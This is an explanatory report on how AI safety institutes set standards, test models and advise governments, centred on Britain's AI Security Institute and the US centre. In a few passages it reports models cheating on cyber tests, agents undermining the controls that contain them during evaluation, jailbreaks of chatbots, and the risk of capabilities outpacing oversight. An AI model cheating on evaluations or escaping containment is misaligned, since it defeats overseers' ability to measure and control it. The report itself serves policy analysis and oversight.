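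A March 2026 update to BABL AI's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) still calls the guideline a draft, 20 months after the first version. Politics may be part of the reason. The second draft cited President Biden's executive order as part of its basis, and President Trump revoked that order the same month. Even if an institute controls the text of a guideline, it needs a government that wants the work finished. The center has since turned to narrower documents, including its November 2026 draft on uplift (NIST SP 2400-801).

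### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

The center launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, agents can now work on their own for hours, manage email and shop for goods. But businesses may be slow to adopt agents they do not trust, or that cannot exchange information with other companies' systems.

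NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) covers standards, protocols and research. On standards, NIST writes voluntary guidelines to inform industry's own standards and tries to keep the United States in the lead at international standards bodies. On protocols, the shared rules agents use to communicate, NIST looks for barriers to compatibility and the National Science Foundation funds open-source work. The research is on security and identity, including how a system can verify which agent it is dealing with.

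The center began by asking in January for information on how to measure and improve the security of agents, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). It also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on what keeps particular industries from adopting AI. The law firm Pillsbury advised institutions to take part early, before the standards begin to influence procurement requirements and supervisors' actions. Lawyers who advise regulated firms evidently expect voluntary standards to become at least partly compulsory in practice.

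The initiative is mainly about making agents trustworthy and compatible enough for wide use, and overlaps only partly with the cyberattack requirement. Securing agents makes them harder for outsiders to hijack, but even a perfectly secure agent might carry out an attack for its own user.

### The agreement with the General Services Administration

The US center could reach the last stage through government purchasing, although another agency controls that route. On 18 March 2026, the center and the General Services Administration (GSA) announced a memorandum of understanding on USAi, a shared platform where federal agencies try out and compare AI tools. According to *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026), the center is to contribute ways to measure how AI systems perform in agencies' everyday work, guidelines for assessing a system before deployment, and tools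 for measuring its performance afterwards.

The two agencies also planned guidelines and checklists that other agencies can adopt. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, GSA had separately published a draft clause for AI contracts that would give the government the right to evaluate a contractor's system. GSA could assess bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chose. It could presumably also test whether a system helps with cyberattacks, and a vendor would then have to accept that test or give up the contract.

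This gives the center influence, but it does not decide how GSA uses the center's tests. Even if the center supplies a sound test of reliability, GSA can attach it to a clause about ideology. FedScoop could not establish whether the evaluations would cover the "ideological biases" that the president had ordered agencies to avoid.

Government purchasing is also poorly suited to addressing misuse. A federal agency that buys an assistant for its staff has reason to check that it is accurate and secure, but much less reason to pay for a test of whether it could help a stranger attack a power station. Contract requirements also bind only companies that want to sell to the government, so they would not reach a foreign developer that gives its model away.

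### Warner's argument for setting standards

Marc Warner, chief executive of the London company Faculty AI, argued in The Guardian in February 2024 that the UK institute should set standards for others to use in testing instead of trying to do everything itself. He warned that it could end up "red teaming everything" and build up a backlog because it lacked the capacity to test every model quickly. If it wrote excellent standards, other governments and companies could do the red teaming, which he called "a much more scalable, long-term vision".

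Warner knew the work well, since Faculty had contracts with the institute that included testing whether prompts could make models break their own safety guidelines. Faculty might also gain from a larger market for testing. But the worry about capacity was justified, since the institute said that month that it could not test every released model and would concentrate on the most advanced. AI companies were already pressing the government to speed up. Testing has since become more laborious in at least one way, because staff now read transcripts by hand to catch cheating.

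The government replied that states "need to play a key role" in testing, but that does not really address the backlog. A better reply is that the science of measuring AI is young, and people who do not run tests are likely to write poor standards for testing.

Warner's own example, red teaming, supports this reply. Five months after the interview, NIST published a plan for its international work on AI standards. Araujo and colleagues quote the passage on measurement, which lists shared testing practices among the topics that were urgent and ready for standardisation. But NIST warned that some protocols might need further work before standardisation, and gave AI red teaming as its first example.

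NIST also acknowledged in its guideline on misuse that best practices for evaluating capabilities "remain in flux", and that a low-cost benchmark may suggest a danger that a more realistic test does not confirm. The Software & Information Industry Association, an American trade association, had made a related complaint about the first draft. It wanted the institute to label a practice "aspirational" wherever it could not yet offer technical guidance. The association represents companies that would have to do the work, but its point is reasonable, because developers can't follow an instruction to measure something if no one knows how.

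The UK institute noticed cheating in its cyber tests because it ran the tests itself. A standard written in 2024 might well have required testers to count only captured flags, and everyone who followed it would have missed the cheating.

An institute can shape standards without testing every model. It could run difficult tests on the few most advanced ones, revise its methods when they fail, and publish them for others to use on the rest. The US center already tests models while developing best practices with industry (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). But it publishes so few of its results that it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the tests have improved its guidelines.

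### Duplication of existing bodies

Critics also object that standards bodies already exist. Araujo and colleagues list duplicating the work of these bodies among the main challenges for institutes. In August 2024 the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI had 31 published standards and 35 in development, according to Fort. Britain has its AI Standards Hub, and Europe has three standards organisations. If an institute started publishing formal standards, companies might face competing standards, and Fort expects the older bodies would resist losing their position.

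However, Fort found that the existing bodies had concentrated on terminology and on AI in general, and had done little on the safety of frontier models. The subcommittee's members mostly come from general standards organisations and lack deep knowledge of AI. They consult interested parties in their own countries, which gives well-staffed companies a chance to dominate. Fort suggests that institutes could counter this by advising the national delegations on behalf of the public.

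NIST guidelines are also free to read, whereas ISO and IEC earn royalties from their standards and keep most of them behind a paywall. Free access matters to a university laboratory or a small company that wants to run the same test as a government.

The objection therefore counts against an institute that tries to replace ISO, but very little against one that gives existing bodies tested methods and people who understand them. Araujo and colleagues point out that institutes could also make the process faster and better, because they bring money and specialist knowledge that standards bodies lack.

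### Slow procedures and fast models

Delay is a more serious problem. ISO and IEC wait for proposals from their members and then need agreement among many countries. They typically revise a standard every five years, though a committee can start a revision at any time. A standard that named The Last Ones as its test in April 2026 would have been much less useful by late July, when several models could finish the attack.

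Guidelines can also be slow to finish. While the US center's guideline on misuse remained a draft, the best models went from completing beginner-level cyber tasks to completing some expert-level ones. Its seven objectives still suit the newer models well, because they recommend measuring the risk without naming a particular test.

Process standards could offer a way round the delay. Fort separates them from standards for measurement and performance, which go out of date faster. A process standard could require a developer to use a cyber test that its strongest current model cannot yet pass, record the tools and time allowed, and repeat the test after each major update. An institute could then replace the test as often as necessary without revising the standard.

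The drawback of this approach is looser enforcement. A regulator can easily check whether a company ran a named test and reached a named score, but checking whether the company chose a sufficiently difficult test is much harder, and a developer in a hurry has an incentive to choose an easy one. The regulator would need expert advice on which tests are currently good enough, and an institute that still runs tests could provide it.

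Standards bodies can also publish in steps. ETSI issued its AI security requirements as a technical specification before turning them into a full European Standard, which carries more weight. Companies could start using the specification before the formal vote.

### International standards and the G20

Fort considers three groups that could write international standards with the help of institutes, and judges each by its speed, legitimacy and expertise. The signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 agreement between ten countries and the EU, could move quickly and have plenty of expertise, but other countries might reject rules made by a group of mostly rich allies. Talks between the United States and China, possibly with the Seoul signatories, would be slower and would suit subjects that build trust, such as incident response plans. The ISO/IEC subcommittee had 39 participating members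 and the most legitimacy, but it was the slowest and had the least AI expertise.

She would use all three and have institutes keep the work consistent. For example, allies could agree on a cyber test and later submit it to ISO and IEC. That seems sensible, although the countries most likely to object would see the text last.

Fort noted in 2024 that the UK institute would need a broader mandate and more staff to take on such work. The mandate has since grown. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* included collaboration on technical standards. The two governments agreed to work on interoperable standards and to choose priorities for common international standards, according to the statement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*.

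Around the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave the institute a larger task. It was to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami in December, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The institute had just briefed him by letter on the growing risks. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants it to produce a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He proposed four guardrails:

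- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

There was no sign of the promised standards by 5 December 2026.

The guardrails are goals, and an institute would have to turn them into something testable. A test for cyberattacks would fall under the last guardrail. The institute could specify the test, but G20 leaders would decide whether to endorse it, and each country would then decide whether to make it law.

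In September all G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed the American-drafted Carolina Principles, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. These non-binding guidelines favour rules for particular sectors and urge countries not to create new regulators for AI. Leaders were due to adopt them formally at the December summit. A testing standard could fit within them, since existing regulators and government buyers could use it. Independent checks on developers might be harder to agree on if they seemed to need a new authority.

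Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. There is some common ground on the risks. Araujo and colleagues describe technical guidance in which TC260, a Chinese standards group, tells companies to pay attention to AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps to make biological weapons, though it requires no specific measures. But the same guidance treats incitement to overthrow the socialist system as a safety risk, so a common standard would probably have to cover dangerous capabilities and leave out political content.

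## How does an institute advise governments and companies, and is the advice followed?

It can be hard to tell how much an institute's advice influenced a decision, because most advice is private and a head of government hears from many people at once. On 30 November 2026, the day after the UK institute's directors wrote to warn him about AI, Burnham promised the new international standards and announced several other steps, so their advice seems to have worked. Earlier that year, the American government blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The US center seems to have run tests only days before, but reportedly had little say in the decision.

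### Channels of advice

Private briefings are the most direct way for an institute to give advice. A minister can ask a tester what a new model can do, and the tester can give details that neither the developer nor the security services would want published. As a result, outsiders can rarely compare the advice with the decision that followed.

Advice can reach the head of government faster when someone at the institute also holds a post close to them. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser in mid-2026. Someone with both jobs can take a worrying test result to the prime minister without waiting for a department to pass it on. But the arrangement depends on the prime minister, and Burnham, who took office that July, was free to choose someone else.

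Published reports reach far more people. In December 2025 the institute released its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing. Its staff now needed several hours to find a universal, or general-purpose, jailbreak, compared with minutes for an earlier generation of models, but every system they tested was still vulnerable. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the report was not intended to make policy recommendations. This keeps a scientific body out of political arguments, but it also makes it hard to say whether anyone followed such a report. A minister could cite the jailbreak finding as evidence either that companies are fixing the problem or that they have failed to.

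The International AI Safety Report, which the UK institute supported, has the same limitation, because scientists supplied the evidence on risk but a minister chose how to introduce it. In January 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, sent the final version to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) opened the covering letter with the government's "bold new AI blueprint to accelerate growth".

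Institutes also advise other officials, some of whom have powers the institutes lack. The US center does this through its taskforce on national security testing. The UK institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, and contributes to regulators' work, according to Transformer.

Institutes advise developers privately after a test, and sometimes publicly. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* set out the practices the institute thought developers most urgently needed, because risks were now emerging while companies were still building a model. The institute wrote that it was not seeking to mandate anything, but it hoped the resulting best practice would later inform formal standards. This kind of advice is therefore hard to separate from early standards work.

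Other companies tend to hear from ministers. On 15 April 2026, eight days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the technology secretary and a Cabinet Office minister wrote an open letter to business leaders. They warned that new models could do work that had required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reported the warning alongside the UK institute's test results for Mythos. This is probably the institute's quickest advice, but there is no good measure of how many businesses improved their defences.

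Members of Parliament have found it harder to get access to the institute. In July 2026 a committee of the UK Parliament asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the future of the workforce. The institute took almost two months to answer, then proposed a date in the conference recess, when members would be away. The committee complained that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way. An institute inside a government department works for ministers, so legislators may have to wait for the same expertise.

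### The letter of 29 November 2026

The UK institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham received it on a Sunday and read two passages from it the next day to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Byrne (2026) published a transcript of the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

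The directors were most concerned that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that this seems to be speeding up development. This might end in recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. They concluded that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

Inc. Russia (2026), a business magazine, reported that the directors drew on three years of the institute's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. At Anthropic, Claude models did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic had not yet recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing agents whose daily output equalled almost six eight-hour working days, up from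 about half a day at the start of the year. In September, at OpenAI's customer prices, those agents would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

This could become dangerous without full automation. If models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and any errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Governments might also find out late, because companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, the directors added that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun.

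The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". They knew of no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

The directors called both the extent of the acceleration and their own conclusion "highly uncertain". Shortages of computing power or new training data could slow progress, as could the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Much of the data also came from the developers' internal estimates, and the most striking figures in the letter describe work inside Anthropic and OpenAI that the institute could not fully observe.

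Burnham read both hedges aloud to the MPs, then added that recursive self-improvement seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript this is Burnham's own comment, made after the first quotation ends, but The Straits Times attributed it to the institute. Newspapers can attribute a stronger claim to advisers than they made, even when the advisers are careful about uncertainty.

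### What the letter changed

Burnham asked the AI Security Institute to publish its letter, and his office did so that afternoon, ten minutes after a government press release that listed what he planned to do. Officials probably did not devise all the steps in one day, and several had a longer history.

| Step announced on 30 November | What came before | Likely effect of the letter |
|---|---|---|
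| AI at the top of Britain's G20 agenda | Burnham's speech to the United Nations in September | Greater urgency |
| Details of new international standards before the Miami meeting | The September speech and the institute's plans of 12 October | Little; the institute was already doing the work |
| Four guardrails for AI | Talks with companies and other leaders, and a report by MPs in mid-November | Public evidence for them |
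| A cabinet committee on AI, with Burnham in the chair | No clear precursor | Possibly some |
| Reviews of government cyber defences | A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November | Little |

The G20 priority is the clearest case of something already planned. The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026) reported in September on a speech in which Burnham said he wanted Britain to act as an "honest broker" and to seek "a single set of global principles and standards". The institute's October guidance for developers was part of its response to that speech. In the November letter, the directors told the prime minister they would publish draft voluntary standards within weeks, which was work he had already asked for. The drafts would cover monitoring frontier models, making automated research more transparent, and managing risk.

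Burnham told the MPs that the guardrails came from conversations with AI companies and other leaders as well as from the institute. He had phoned Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, on 28 November, the day before the letter. Some people in the companies had told him that governments needed to intervene. Byrne, one of the MPs who questioned him, pointed out that the principles echoed a report to the House of Commons from a couple of weeks earlier.

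The cyberattack, which had forced the work and pensions department to take services offline, gave Burnham another reason to act. He said the attackers had used AI tools. Organisations had also reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. In The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the journalist Tom Ough writes that the attack and the letter together got Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

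The cabinet committee is the change that the institute is most likely to have brought about. 10 Downing Street described it as new, and it gives ministers a regular place to discuss the institute's findings. But according to the press release, Burnham had also talked with the institute over the preceding days. If the institute persuaded him, it probably did so in those conversations, and the letter then gave him something to show the public.

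Amodei announced on the same Monday that Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safety, according to WSOC-TV. Burnham had pressed him about the risks two days earlier, but nothing suggests that the call or the letter caused the delay, so it doesn't show that the institute influenced Anthropic.

So far the government has mostly stated intentions. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported on 4 December that Burnham would outline his ideas at the Miami meeting later that month. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute, but they remain free to decline. Byrne told him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without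 human control, Burnham warns*, Stuart Harvey, who runs a software company, doubts that developers will be transparent voluntarily and suggests making transparency a condition of operating in Britain. The institute can recommend this condition, but only Parliament could impose it.

### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

The American government took much more drastic action in 2026. By July it had imposed export controls, which restrict foreign access to a technology, on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reported that the US center, which tests models for the government, was only peripherally involved in any of these decisions.

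The center had plenty of information. Its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what Anthropic's technology could do, and his staff seem to have run their own tests days before the models went offline. The Commerce Department then formally decided to block the models.

According to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle among people with access to President Trump, including David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI; Susie Wiles, the chief of staff; Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary; and several business leaders. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, apparently had less influence than the others, although his department issued the order.

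Politico named seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos. They included Lutnick, Bessent, the national cyber director and the Commerce official in charge of export controls, but nobody from the center. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, argued for demands friendlier to industry.

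The government's change of course on GPT-5.6 shows that officials were willing to hold up a release, but there is no public account of which evidence persuaded them to let it go ahead.

This story calls for caution because Transformer was arguing for a stronger center and got some of its information from unnamed sources. More importantly, the center's advice is not public. The government overruled the center's staff if they told Lutnick that the risk was manageable, but if they told him that the models were too dangerous to export, it did what they would have wanted, even if it acted for other reasons. The reporting supports only the conclusion that the center's tests did not decide the matter.

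The administration still seems to want the center's technical help. Transformer reported that the center was to play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards for AI models that the White House was then preparing. The October plan to move some of the center's officials to the White House also suggests that someone there had noticed that the testers were far removed from the people making decisions.

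### The Office of Technology Assessment

The United States once had a technical body that only advised, with no power to regulate and no testing programme. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 so that legislators would not have to rely on the president's agencies for analysis of new technology. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it.

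Congressional committees asked the office for studies. Its staff, about 200 by the end, gathered panels of outside experts and interested groups, sent drafts out for review, and set out the options without recommending one. They produced about 750 reports in all, on subjects as different as acid rain and the effects of nuclear war.

Some of this work probably affected the law. In 1983 the office reviewed the research on lie detectors and found little evidence that they worked for screening employees. Supporters of a ban cited the review, and in 1988 Congress stopped most private employers from using lie detectors to screen job applicants. Trade unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned for a ban, so the review was at most part of the reason for the law.

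Other reports drew opposition, including a 1984 paper on President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. The physicist Ashton Carter, later a defense secretary, wrote it for the office and argued that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to be the basis for policy. The Pentagon asked for the paper to be withdrawn, but the office refused. Some Republicans came to see the office as biased against them, despite its balanced board.

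Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and they began with Congress's own budget, which funded the Office of Technology Assessment. The office cost a little over $20 million a year. Critics said that its reports often arrived too late to help with legislation, since a full study could take 18 months or more. They also said that other bodies could do the work. Some Republicans defended the office, but Congress ended its funding and it closed in September 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created it, but attempts to revive it have failed.

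An advisory body can be closed even if its advice is good. Few people outside Congress needed the office to do their jobs, so closing it caused little immediate trouble. An institute that also tests models has more users, because developers want to learn about flaws before attackers find them.

But the closure is weak evidence that an advice-only body cannot work. The office lasted for more than two decades, and Congress cut it partly to show thrift. A hostile government could close a testing body for the same reason. The office's staff could also learn a great deal about acid rain or lie detectors from published research and outside experts. AI advisers lack that advantage because much of the important information about frontier models is inside a few companies.

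### What influence seems to depend on

These cases suggest some conditions for influence but cannot prove them. The British and American examples differ in almost every respect, including the size of the institute, the system of government and the politics of the leader. Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The decisions also differed, since Burnham's steps cost the companies little and fitted his existing plans, while the American controls restricted a leading company's products. Both cases are also known because they were dramatic. If an institute talked a minister out of a bad policy in a private briefing, there might be no public record of it.

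Timing helped the UK institute. Its letter arrived just after a serious cyberattack, just before a parliamentary hearing, and while Burnham was preparing for the G20. The OTA was slow, which gave its critics one of their better arguments. Good timing can't be enough, though, because the US center had its test results within days of the decision on Mythos and Fable.

Proximity and trust more plausibly explain the difference. The UK institute spoke directly to the prime minister. The US center is two levels down in the Commerce Department, and the people who shaped the decision on Anthropic's models were mostly in the White House or close to it. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, also called the UK institute a "global asset" and credited Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, with creating it. The US center had no such standing with the White House, which in April had removed the center's new director,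 a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. The OTA's history shows that one party's trust is not enough if the other party later controls the budget.

An institute's own evidence gives decision-makers a reason to listen to it instead of a company or a lobbyist. The UK institute was already tracking the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete alone. Between December 2025 and February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months to under five, ITPro reported. Burnham could get that trend from his own testers. Without them, the directors would have had to rely even more on figures that Anthropic and OpenAI chose to share.

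## Can one body test, set standards and advise without conflict?

The UK institute could warn Burnham with some authority because its own staff had run many of the tests. This is the main argument for giving one body several jobs, while the main objection is that staff may do one job badly to protect another. Governments have dealt with the same problem in quite different ways for nuclear reactors, aircraft, food and cars.

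### Why combine the functions

People who run tests learn things that standards writers need to know. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent undermines the controls meant to contain it during training or evaluation. One is to confirm that agents are contained before they resume work. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices draw on the US center's experience running secure tests and on older frameworks for cybersecurity incidents.

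Testers also know what a score leaves out. When Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, the UK institute's industrial range, the testers knew that it had never reached the industrial equipment, so the result didn't show whether it could attack that equipment. An adviser who saw only the failure might have told a minister that power stations were safe from the model. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the institute's findings as part of its daily work with AI companies and national security partners, so officials can presumably ask the people who ran the tests about a result's limits.

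Advising governments also helps testers choose what to measure, because they learn which results would affect a decision. Before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, which nobody could then recall, governments needed to know what a hacker could do with the model. The British and American institutes published preliminary results four days before the planned release. Waiting until September for a more thorough report would have produced better science, but the results would have been much less useful to governments.

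### How the functions conflict

An institute that tests models against its own standard has a reason to defend the standard. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) suggest in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Inspect, the UK institute's testing software, could become the industry standard. This would make testing cheaper for new firms. But if the institute then found a flaw in Inspect that inflated scores, it would have to announce that years of results, including its own, were wrong.

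The institute already has a smaller version of this problem. It is drafting voluntary standards on monitoring frontier models, months after its own cyber test went wrong without live monitoring. That experience should improve the standards, but it also gives the institute a reason to avoid any requirement that would make its past conduct look negligent. The institute did publish its mistakes, which is some evidence that it can resist that incentive.

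Advisers are instead tempted to present findings to favour the policy they prefer. An adviser who wanted to restrict Mythos Preview could truthfully tell a minister that it was the first model to take over the UK institute's simulated company network. One who opposed restrictions could reply, also truthfully, that it usually failed, even with nobody defending the network. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that disclosure and recusal can manage evaluators' financial conflicts, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain.

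An institute that depends on companies for access to their models may also soften its advice about them. In the autumn of 2026 the UK institute lost early access to new models for 17 days after the White House asked companies to withhold them, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount. If the institute's directors told ministers that a company was reckless, they might wait longer for that company's next model. There is no public evidence that they have held back criticism for this reason, but most of their advice is private, so outsiders would probably not notice.

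Helping a company and judging it are also hard to combine. In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the UK institute's red team had broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said of the developers, "They actually strengthen their system with us." This work is useful, but when the team tests the repaired model, it is partly assessing its own advice. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the record of a technical workshop, warns that the same organisation should not provide services to developers and later audit them.

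The UK institute avoids the worst of this conflict because it does not pass or fail models. The conflict would be sharper under a plan that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published in July 2026. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, he proposed a standards body to test frontier models, funded by AI companies and backed by Washington, with a mostly independent board. Companies would submit their models voluntarily at first, but would later need a pass to deploy them in the United States. The body would then judge its funders' models against its own tests, with large sums depending on each result.

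### Assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it

The usual remedy for these conflicts is to separate assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it. The classic source is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), often called the Red Book. In the 1970s American agencies fought bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other possible causes of cancer. Critics wanted to take the scientific work away from regulators, and Congress ordered a study of whether that would help.

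The study defined risk assessment as the use of facts to define the health effects of exposure to a hazard. Risk management is the choice among policies, in which officials combine the assessment with engineering data and with social, economic and political concerns. A full assessment has four steps:

- hazard identification, which asks whether a substance causes a particular harm;
- dose-response assessment, which asks how the probability of harm changes with the amount of exposure;
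- exposure assessment, which asks how much exposure people have, before or after controls;
- risk characterisation, which describes the overall risk and how uncertain it is.

These steps apply reasonably well to AI, and they show how much a typical evaluation leaves out. Tests on the UK institute's cyber range identified a hazard, since Mythos Preview could carry out a full attack. They also gave something like a dose-response result, because the model was still improving when it reached its token limit. But they could not show how many people would try such an attack or how many real networks are as weak as the simulated one. A minister also needs those numbers, which have to come from the police, the intelligence agencies and the companies that run the networks.

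Even a full assessment involves choices that data cannot settle. Toxicologists often know what a high dose does but must infer what a low dose would do, and the estimate depends on the mathematical model they use. The Red Book called these choices "risk assessment policy" to distinguish them from the broader political choices in risk management. It recommended that agencies agree on guidelines for making them and explain in writing why they chose one inference over another. AI testers face a similar choice when they use results from an undefended range to estimate the danger to a company with a security team.

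The committee nevertheless rejected the proposal to move risk assessment into a separate organisation. It compared four regulatory agencies with different structures and found that none had a clear advantage. A new organisation would not solve the basic problem, a lack of good data, and its assessors would be slower to respond when regulators needed an answer. The committee preferred to keep assessors and decision-makers in contact, have independent scientists review important assessments, and require agencies to document the findings separately from the reasons for a policy.

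### Jasanoff's objection

Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law, thinks that even the conceptual distinction causes problems. In *Back from the Brink* (2017), she says the Red Book labelled risk assessment a science, although assessors must combine facts with judgments that depend on public values. Opponents of a regulation could then point to any judgment in the assessment and accuse the agency of corrupting science, because the agency had implied that the assessment contained no judgments.

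People also fight over where to draw the line between science and policy. In a paper on the regulation of carcinogens, Jasanoff describes how scientists, officials and interest groups each draw it where it gives them the right to interpret the evidence. For instance, an AI company might call a finding it dislikes "policy", and a minister might call a decision "scientific" to avoid the blame. Hudson, in *Boundary work*, quotes a summary of Jasanoff's 1990 study of scientific advisers, which found that blurring the line can lead to more productive policy than deliberately enforcing it.

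The Red Book had conceded part of this by acknowledging that risk assessments contain policy judgments. The remaining disagreement is whether the distinction is still worth drawing. Jasanoff is clearly right that values enter early. The UK institute made a value judgment when it put cyberattacks and weapons ahead of unfair treatment by chatbots, and no experiment could have settled that choice. But a minister can still ask how often a model completed an attack and get an answer that does not depend on anyone's politics.

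Jasanoff still thinks some claims are better than others. She wants regulators to aim for "serviceable truths", which are scientifically acceptable, firm enough to support a decision, and fair to the people exposed to the risk. She suggests asking who claims to know something, whose questions they are answering, what evidence they have, who can criticise it, and how disagreements end. An institute can answer most of these questions by publishing its methods, but if it only briefs ministers in private, it cannot answer them to anyone else's satisfaction.

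### Pielke's roles for experts

Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, starts from what experts do for the people they advise. In Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, "science arbiters" answer factual questions, "honest brokers" clarify or widen the range of options, and "issue advocates" try to narrow the range, often to one. (There is also a "pure scientist" who stays out of policy altogether, but Pielke doubts that many exist.)

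If a minister were worried about Mythos Preview, an arbiter would report how often it can take over a weakly defended network. An honest broker would explain that the minister could ask for a later release, ask the company to give defenders access first, or leave the release alone and help hospitals update their software, and would describe the possible drawbacks of each. An advocate would urge the minister to delay the release. Pielke regards advocacy as a normal part of democracy, but he objects to "stealth" advocates, who push for a policy while pretending only to report the science.

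AI safety institutes move among these roles. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* contained no policy recommendations, so the institute's staff were acting as arbiters. In its October 2026 guidance for developers, the institute argued for particular practices, which is a mild form of advocacy. An institute can reasonably do both if readers can tell which role it is playing. Pielke also thinks committees make better arbiters and brokers than individuals, because every expert has biases and few know everything relevant. The Office of Technology Assessment worked this way, with outside panels and lists of options.

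*From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, a reply on the website of the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), doubts that anyone can be a neutral broker. It draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who held that all analysis serves some interests more than others. His ideal is a "thoughtful partisan" who accepts this and still tries to help solve the problem. This is a reasonable warning about lists of options, since whoever writes the list decides what to leave off. But a minister can notice a missing option more easily when given three options with their costs than when given a single recommendation.

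### Four ways of dividing the work

The theory does not settle whether a government should divide the work between organisations or within one. Older safety bodies offer some evidence, although they differ in many ways besides structure.

| Body | Evidence it produces | Who makes the rules | Does it promote the industry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission (until 1975) | Research on reactor safety | The same body | Yes |
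| National Transportation Safety Board | Investigations of accidents | Other agencies | No |
| European Food Safety Authority | Reviews of existing studies | European Commission, Parliament and member states | No |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Crash tests and accident data | The same body | No |

#### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already made the country's nuclear weapons, to encourage private nuclear power and also regulate its safety. Congress wanted rules that protected the public without holding back a new industry, and it seemed natural to give the work to the only agency that understood reactors.

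During the 1960s, critics increasingly argued that the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over as regulator, the AEC put its military and promotional duties first, and this gradually damaged its credibility on safety. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the AEC's own researchers questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work as well as the agency assumed. Combining functions had given the AEC expertise, but its leaders still did not listen to these researchers.

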